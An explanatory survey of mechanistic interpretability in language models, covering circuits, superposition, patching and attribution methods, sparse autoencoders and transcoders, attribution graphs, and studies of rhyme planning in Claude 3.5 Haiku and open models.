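# Circuits and representations found inside language models, and how much of them people can understand

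## What is a circuit, and when does one count as understood?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model adds two numbers or recalls a capital city. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those rules from the trained network, much as a programmer might work back from compiled software to readable source code. Its central object of study is the circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one recognisable job.

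The circuits programme began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, neuron by neuron. They proposed that such networks consist of understandable features, that the weights join these features into circuits which people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. They called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the third. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. They started with models of at most two layers, from which they had removed one of the two main kinds of component. GPT-3 has 96 layers and both kinds. More work in this line has since appeared in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits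 Thread*, whose stated aim is to turn transformer language models into computer programs that people can understand.

### One prompt through a transformer

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the example text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The model splits the name "Dursley" into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so the natural continuation is "urs".

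The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers). From then on, each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A standard layer adds to it twice, once from a set of parallel attention heads and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block.

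An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At the current position t it computes a query vector, and at each position s up to and including t it computes a key vector. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more weight position s gets, and a function called softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The head then adds to the stream at t:

output at t = Σₛ A(t,s) · W_O W_V hₛ

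where hₛ is the residual stream at position s, A(t,s) is the attention weight, and W_O and W_V are learned matrices. The weights A settle where the information comes from, and the product W_O W_V settles what the head carries over. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two matters are separable.

In a toy model, two attention heads are enough to continue "Mr D" with "urs" when "D" was followed by "urs" earlier in the text. A head in an early layer attends from every position to the one just before it, so at "urs" it adds a mark that amounts to "D came before this". At the final "D", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches such marks, so it attends mostly to "urs" and copies that token's identity to the final position. The pair is called an induction circuit.

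An MLP block works on each position separately. It computes

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

which means that it stretches the residual vector h into a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number, and projects the result back down. In the original transformer σ was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the usual division of labour: attention heads route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts.

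After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, the later head's contribution raises the logit of "urs".

### Why a model can be drawn as a graph

Because each component only ever adds to the stream, the vector after L layers is a plain sum:

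h_L = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1 to L

Here h₀ is the embedding, and Attnₖ and MLPₖ are what layer k's attention heads and MLP block added. Since the unembedding is a linear map, the logit of "urs" also splits into one contribution per component. One of these comes from h₀ itself and passes through no layer at all. It can only express which token tends to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each component. For any fixed input it comes close to multiplying everything by one number, so the sum survives.)

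The input to any component is likewise the sum of everything that earlier components wrote. A researcher can therefore change one term, such as what the early head in the Dursley example passed to the later one, and leave the rest of the sum alone. Each term can be drawn as an arrow from one component to another, and an arrow can skip layers because a contribution stays in the stream until something cancels it. The arrows form a directed graph without loops, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes. A circuit is a small subgraph that is responsible for a given behaviour.

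*Zoom In* used the word "circuit" somewhat differently. Its nodes were features and its arrows were the weights between them, whereas most later work on transformers uses whole components as nodes. This choice greatly affects how many nodes there are to study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 nodes in models of roughly two to four billion parameters when each node was a head or an MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each node was a single MLP neuron.

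*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) strictly defines the best circuit as the smallest set of arrows such that removing all the others leaves the behaviour unchanged. There are too many possibilities to try them all, since even 234 nodes allow about 10⁷⁰ different selections, before counting the choices among arrows. Scoring each arrow and adding up the scores doesn't work either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of altering one arrow can depend on another arrow that enters the same component, because the component responds nonlinearly to their sum.

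### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is a fact about the architecture: anyone can count them. The nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives researchers a reason to hope that single neurons mean something. The residual stream offers no such reason. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so in theory its individual coordinates are arbitrary. (In practice some of them do stand out, a quirk that Anthropic provisionally traced to the training algorithm.)

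A representation is a pattern of activations that carries a piece of information, such as a number or a name. A feature is a direction or pattern taken to stand for one property, and calling something a feature is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict whether the concept it stands for is present, and that changing this activity should change the model's behaviour where the concept is concerned. They add that the concept need not have a name in any human language. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

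Researchers often don't find one feature per neuron, which would be the simplest arrangement. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars, because images built to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Neurons like this, called polysemantic, quickly make circuits hard to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them has to serve 25 possible connections.

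The leading explanation, though a disputed one, is superposition. On this hypothesis a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place them at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Any two different directions here have a dot product of −0.5, which is the interference. If A alone is active at strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the original values of 1, 0 and 0.

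If A and B are both active, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, A and B have half their true strength. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and none of the features can be recovered. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7 percent of inputs, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time.

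The two coordinates also show how polysemantic neurons could arise. The first goes up for A and down for B and C, and the second goes up for B and down for C. Each coordinate responds to more than one feature, even though each feature has its own direction.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network with a ReLU stored only the two most important features when features were often active, and stored more when they were rarely active. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more than two. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The experiments establish that superposition can occur in a trained network, but Elhage,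 Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The superposition hypothesis has nevertheless shaped the field's tools, above all the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### Four levels of understanding

Researchers who say they understand a circuit may know where a computation happens, what each part responds to, what algorithm the parts carry out, or everything the model does on the task. These are very different kinds of understanding, as the Dursley example shows.

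Researchers can locate a circuit without knowing what its parts do. They could switch off each component in turn, check whether "urs" is still the top prediction, and so find the two heads. Software can do this, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that automated circuit discovery generally returns only a subgraph, and people still have to work out what each node does.

Labelling the parts means describing what activates each one, what it changes later in the model, or preferably both. Here the labels would be "attends to the previous token" and "attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token". Both labels could be right even if nobody understood the link between the heads, because the later head's label does not explain how it finds that token.

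The algorithm supplies that link. The early head marks each token with the one before it. The later head searches those marks for the current token and copies the token that carries the matching mark. A person can follow these steps with pencil and paper and predict "urs". A demanding check at this level is to rebuild the mechanism by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for a family of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1. They read an algorithm off the weights, set new weights to carry it out, and got units that behaved much like the originals.

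Accounting for all of the behaviour is much harder. Suppose the text had also mentioned a Mr Dobson, split into "D", "ob" and "son". The current token "D" now has two earlier copies with different successors, so the pencil-and-paper rule gives two answers, while the model still gives one set of probabilities. Which name gets the higher probability depends on the exact attention scores, which must add up to 1, and on the contributions of the other heads, the MLP blocks and the direct path from the embedding. The location has not changed and the algorithm is not wrong, but the algorithm no longer predicts the output. Even on the original prompt, it did not determine whether "urs" should get a probability of 40 percent or 95 percent.

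Many of the curve detectors' smaller weights also remained unexplained, and *Zoom In* allows that some other, rare stimulus might activate the detectors too. Barez and colleagues treat such gaps as normal in the field, since an analysis can find a real causal pathway without finding the others that contribute to the same behaviour.

A circuit can match the full model's average behavior without matching it on individual prompts. If the full model prefers the right token by 3 logits on each of two prompts, and the circuit, run alone, prefers it by 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3, but the circuit is off by 2 logits on each prompt. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that real circuits behave this way, approximating a model well over a whole task but poorly on individual examples.

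Whether a circuit counts as understood depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A partial account may be enough for the practical goal. Understanding also depends on the range of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, so an account that is complete for texts with one repeated name may be incomplete for texts with two. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so they test their search method on models built with known circuits.

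## How are circuits found among attention heads and layers?

Researchers find most circuits by changing what one part of a model passes on and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine behind several early circuits. A researcher picks a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a number that measures it, then decides which units to treat as nodes. The researcher then does many rounds of patching to remove every connection that the behaviour doesn't need.

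### Two prompts and a number

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) studies GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on six tasks, including subject-verb agreement. In this task, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". Only one token differs, so every activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

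The metric can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A component that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change this difference.

The pair of prompts limits what the search can find. Some of the model's computation, such as predicting that a verb comes next, is the same for singular and plural subjects. A component that does only this computation has the same activation in both runs, so swapping the activations changes nothing and the component scores zero. The resulting circuit covers how the model handles grammatical number but leaves out much of what the model needs to produce "are".

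### Activation patching

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted prompt, storing the activations each time. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the prompts but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt. The model then computes everything downstream of that component as usual.

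Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher reruns the corrupted prompt with the clean output of one attention head, H, and the difference comes out at 1. The normalised recovery is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.6

Restoring this one head closes 60 percent of the gap. A value of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a negative value would mean it pushed the model further towards "is". In practice, researchers average this value over hundreds of prompt pairs.

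Patching also works in the other direction. Putting H's corrupted output into the clean run might lower the difference from 3 to 0.5, half of the gap. Researchers call this noising and use it to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising, which restores a clean value in the corrupted run, tests whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both supply the subject's number and either is enough, noising one has no effect, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one ruins the answer and denoising one has no effect. A component can therefore matter even if it scores zero in one direction.

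Overwriting an activation to remove its information is also called ablation, and there are three common replacements. Say a head outputs 5 on plural prompts and 3 on singular ones. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average, 4, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, such as the 3 from a singular prompt. This head never outputs 0, and later components may rely on its output being near 4, so zero ablation can break the model even on tasks where the difference between singular and plural is irrelevant. The average may also be a value that no real input produces, which is an argument for resampling. Conmy and colleagues mention this argument but chose resampling because more earlier projects had used it. The choice doesn't always matter much. When Li and Subramani ablated circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under zero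 and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

### Patching a single connection

Patching a head's output changes what every later component reads, so the score mixes all the routes from that head to the answer. Path patching isolates one route. To test the connection from H to a later head J, the researcher runs the clean prompt and replaces H's contribution with its corrupted value in J's input only. This is possible because J's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the input to a component v becomes

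Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ aᵤ + (1 − iᵤᵥ) a′ᵤ]

where aᵤ is what the earlier component u wrote in the current run, a′ᵤ is what it wrote on the corrupted prompt, and iᵤᵥ is 1 for a connection left alone and 0 for a corrupted one.

Corrupting H everywhere lowered the difference by 2.5 in the example. Suppose that corrupting H only in J's input lowers the difference by 1.5, and corrupting only H's direct contribution to the final logits lowers it by 0.5. H then affects the difference mainly through J. The remaining 0.5 may come from paths through other components or from an interaction between connections.

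Researchers can further split a connection into an attention head by whether it feeds the head's queries, keys or values. In the Dursley example, the early head marks "urs" as the token that came after "D", and the later head uses that mark to attend to "urs". Corrupting the early head's contribution to the later head's keys should destroy the prediction. Corrupting its contribution to the values should have little effect, because the identity of "urs" comes from the token's own embedding.

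### Automated search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output, too many to patch by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the value of one incoming connection at a time with the corrupted value and reruns the model. It then measures how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

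One test of ACDC used the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 connections, which covered all five types of component in the known circuit. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Each time ACDC deletes a connection, it changes the graph in which it tests the next one, so the order of testing can affect the result. If two heads are interchangeable, the one ACDC tests first appears unnecessary, so ACDC removes it, and the other then becomes necessary. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect the result in one case. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on one copying task and got circuits with different connections that did the same job.

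### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced, replaces those runs with an estimate from calculus. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies it to connections. The score for the connection from u to v is

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂xᵥ

where M is the metric and xᵥ is the input to v. The difference in brackets is how much u's contribution changes between the two prompts, and the gradient is how fast the metric responds to a small change in v's input. One backward pass yields the gradients for all components, and two forward passes yield all the activations. Three passes thus score all 32,491 connections.

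EAP's estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate as on the clean prompt. Suppose the metric is M = min(a, 1), which rises with the activation a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, and suppose a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Actually patching the activation lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP's score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and a researcher relying on it would discard a connection that the whole answer depends on.

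EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂xᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here *e* and *e*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on blends of the two. (The original formulas use a loss equal to minus the metric, which only flips the signs.) If *a* changes evenly with the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the lowest value and 0 at the rest, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. More steps bring the score closer to −1. Hanna and colleagues settled on five, which takes roughly a dozen passes instead of three.

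EAP-IG improved on EAP by a large margin on some tasks. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 connections, because they were missing an essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG scored that connection highly. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task, the circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 percent of the model's performance, while circuits built from real patching effects on the logit difference passed 80 percent. EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer to the real effects than EAP's, but EAP-IG was better at identifying the few dozen connections that mattered most.

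*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which needs only three passes, like attribution patching, but changes the rules of the backward pass. It treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, and replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In the example above, that ratio is 1/3 on the clean prompt, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which equals the true effect. The match is exact only because the corrupted activation is 0. If it were 0.5, the true effect would be −0.5 and the estimate about −0.83.

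On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP's scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP also requires the researcher to choose suitable backward rules for each architecture.

### How the methods compare

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much attribution patching differs from real patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. Computing integrated gradients separately for each head reduced the error from 18 to 3 percent for GPT-2 on IOI, but only from 52 to 41 percent for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall.

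Such errors can change which components are included in the circuit. One head that ranked seventh by its real effect on IOI ranked 27th under attribution patching. Zhang and Wang estimate how the gradient changes between the original and patched activations and add that to the score, which moved the head up to 12th. They also devised a score that flags untrustworthy estimates. Correcting only the flagged components gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28 percent of the computation. Approximate scores are therefore best for drawing up a shortlist to check with real patching.

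Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small in *CircuitKIT*, and had each select the same share of heads and MLP blocks. Four of the methods appear below. Unlike the rest, contextual decomposition splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model, using only clean prompts.

| Method | Recovery under patching | Score with everything else set to zero | Known IOI heads found, of 15 | Time, including evaluation |
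|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

The table comes from one random seed, and Seth and colleagues meant it as a check on their software, not a ranking. ACDC scored poorly partly because the set-up forced its set of connections into a fixed number of nodes. The set-up less easily explains the time difference. Contextual decomposition reproduced the behaviour without any of the known heads, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLP blocks. EAP did better than EAP-IG here, but a version of EAP-IG had the best average on MIB, a benchmark that covers more tasks and models.

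### What the researcher has to choose

All of these methods leave decisions to the researcher, including what counts as a node. If each MLP block is one node, a block with thousands of neurons counts the same as one attention head, and circuits tend to include large blocks in place of heads. MLP blocks were about 4 percent of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41 percent of the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from it. In two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG's circuits were more than 93 percent MLP blocks. A researcher can also give each token position its own nodes, which shows where in the text a head acts, but then the prompts must line up position by position.

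The choice of corrupted prompt affects the result just as much. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replaced the second "John" with a third name, which left "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the two names' roles, which made the other name the right answer. Patching from the swapped prompt can make the model favor the wrong name in the clean run, whereas patching from the third-name prompt mostly removes its preference for the right one. The type of ablation can also determine whether a search works at all. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It did poorly when it patched with activations from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched with zeros.

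*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searches for circuits without using corrupted prompts. The method takes several paraphrases of each prompt, computes the gradients of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and looks for directions that the gradients share. It then ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. Across twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings matched or beat those of EAP and related methods, and on IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit. However, testing the rankings still involves patching in corrupted activations, so the evaluation still depends on prompt pairs.

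The metric determines which changes in the model's output count. Logit difference measures only how strongly the model favors one answer over another, while KL divergence measures any change in its predictions and so suits any task. On IOI, ACDC did worse with logit difference than with KL divergence. Plain EAP can't use KL divergence because it takes gradients on the clean prompt, where the model's predictions are compared with themselves and both the divergence and its gradient are zero. EAP-IG can use it because it also takes gradients on blended inputs.

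Finally, the researcher has to decide how large the circuit should be. In ACDC a higher τ gives a smaller circuit, and with EAP, EAP-IG or RelP the researcher keeps a chosen number of top-scoring parts. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the model's connections and at least 85 percent of its performance. They ranked connections by the absolute value of their scores so that the circuits could include components that push against the right answer. Keeping only the helpful connections would have produced circuits that performed better on the task but left out part of what the model does.

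## How are circuits traced through single neurons and learned features?

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks show where a model performs a task, but one MLP block contains thousands of neurons and contributes to many unrelated tasks. Finer methods use smaller nodes, either single neurons or features learned by an auxiliary network. Most researchers have preferred learned features, because a neuron that responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, is hard to label.

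### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one point in the model and computes a much longer list of feature activations, f. It then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. In the original version, training minimises

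‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any one input, and λ sets the balance. (The directions keep a fixed length, since otherwise the network could dodge the penalty by making activations small and directions long.)

The triangle of overlapping features A, B and C from the superposition discussion shows why the second term matters. The vector (1, 0) is A at strength 1, but it is also 3A + 2B + 2C, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Both versions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the total activation is 1 in the first and 7 in the second, so training favours the first. If A and B are both active at strength 1, x is (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that reads and writes with the same three directions, and has no offsets, gets 0.5 for both A and B and rebuilds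 (0.25, 0.43), which is only half of x. Every method that relies on learned features has to deal with such errors.

A transcoder has almost the same form, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training compares m̂ with the block's true output and again rewards sparsity. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes another, so it describes a step of computation, whereas an autoencoder feature describes part of a vector. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) labels a transcoder feature using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers.

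### Sparse feature circuits

Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits out of autoencoder features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their scoring rule, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, is a relative of EAP-IG. If a feature has activation v on the clean prompt and v′ on the corrupted one, its score is

(v − v′) · (1/n) Σₖ ∂M/∂v, with the gradient taken at v′ + (k/n)(v − v′), for k = 1 to n

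This rule blends the feature's two values, rather than the two prompts' embeddings as EAP-IG does. The researcher keeps the features that score above a threshold and counts a feature that matters at two token positions as two nodes. The autoencoder's error can also become a node if it scores high enough, although nobody can label it.

These scores are estimates because the model's nonlinear MLP blocks still lie between one feature and the next. Transcoders replace those blocks, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to the next.

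### Circuit tracing, step by step

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's version of this idea, a method that produces an attribution graph, which maps which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, but they can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

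aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ, for k = 1 to l

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The loss is

Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

where yˡ is the true MLP output at layer l. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features instead of adding up their strengths.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the chains that a person has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in layer 1. But if the model really does pass the information along a chain, the graph doesn't show it.

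The researchers then built a replacement model by replacing the MLP blocks with the features. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, predicted the same top next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with over 80 percent confidence. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent.

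That is too much error for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an "error node", and they copy the attention weights and normalisation scales from the original run and freeze them. By construction, the local model matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

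With these parts frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the directions s writes to the direction t reads, including routes through frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one feature, −0.5 from another and 1 from an error node. Its input is 3.5, and it is active if its threshold is lower than that. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trail goes cold there.

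Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, N² holds the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and the total influence of each node on each other node is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Researchers drop nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default setting typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

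People then sort the remaining nodes into groups called supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, so the three become one supernode. This step depends on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but none of the methods they tried could replace it.

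Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model. They might reverse the sign of every feature in the "Digital" supernode and check whether the features that promote "DA" weaken, as the edges imply. Part of this check can be circular because the usual procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects before that layer agree with the graph's direct edges. The change in the model's final output is therefore better evidence.

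### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise, picking a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

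Tracing back from "rabbit", the researchers found an important group of features at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features had positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the middle word "like", where they fed features that are active before comparisons.

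Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They then suppressed both words and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, trying each token position in turn. Only the newline had any effect on the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time. (One of the lines listed as a success for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare".)

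The evidence is strong for this couplet but weaker for other poems. The test of different positions used one poem, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Rhyme planning in other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accompanied a library for drawing attribution graphs of open models. Several groups have since used attribution graphs and simpler methods to look for rhyme planning in open models, with mostly negative results.

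Given the same carrot line, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) suppressed the model's "habit" features, and the words before the rhyme stayed the same.

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that the future word fits. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", the model must first produce "an". Of five Qwen3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" when needed. Setting its features for the planned word to zero made it worse at this.

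Hanna and Ameisen tested models on couplets by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyming sound and boosting those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which shows forward planning. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. In the typical circuit, the model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

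*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguished information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. Ma and Rui trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to predict the coming rhyme from the newline. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 percent of lines took the new rhyme (95 percent interval, 48 to 78). The rhyme depended on the last word of the first line before about layer 30, and on the newline after that. Five attention heads accounted for about 90 percent of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline did almost nothing. Ma and Rui report that *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had reached a similar result by steering, finding that most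 open models of up to 30 billion parameters relied on the last word of the first line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end of that line. Weak transcoders could have explained this, so Jacopin also replaced the newline's whole residual vector at every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation, because the tested models are much smaller.

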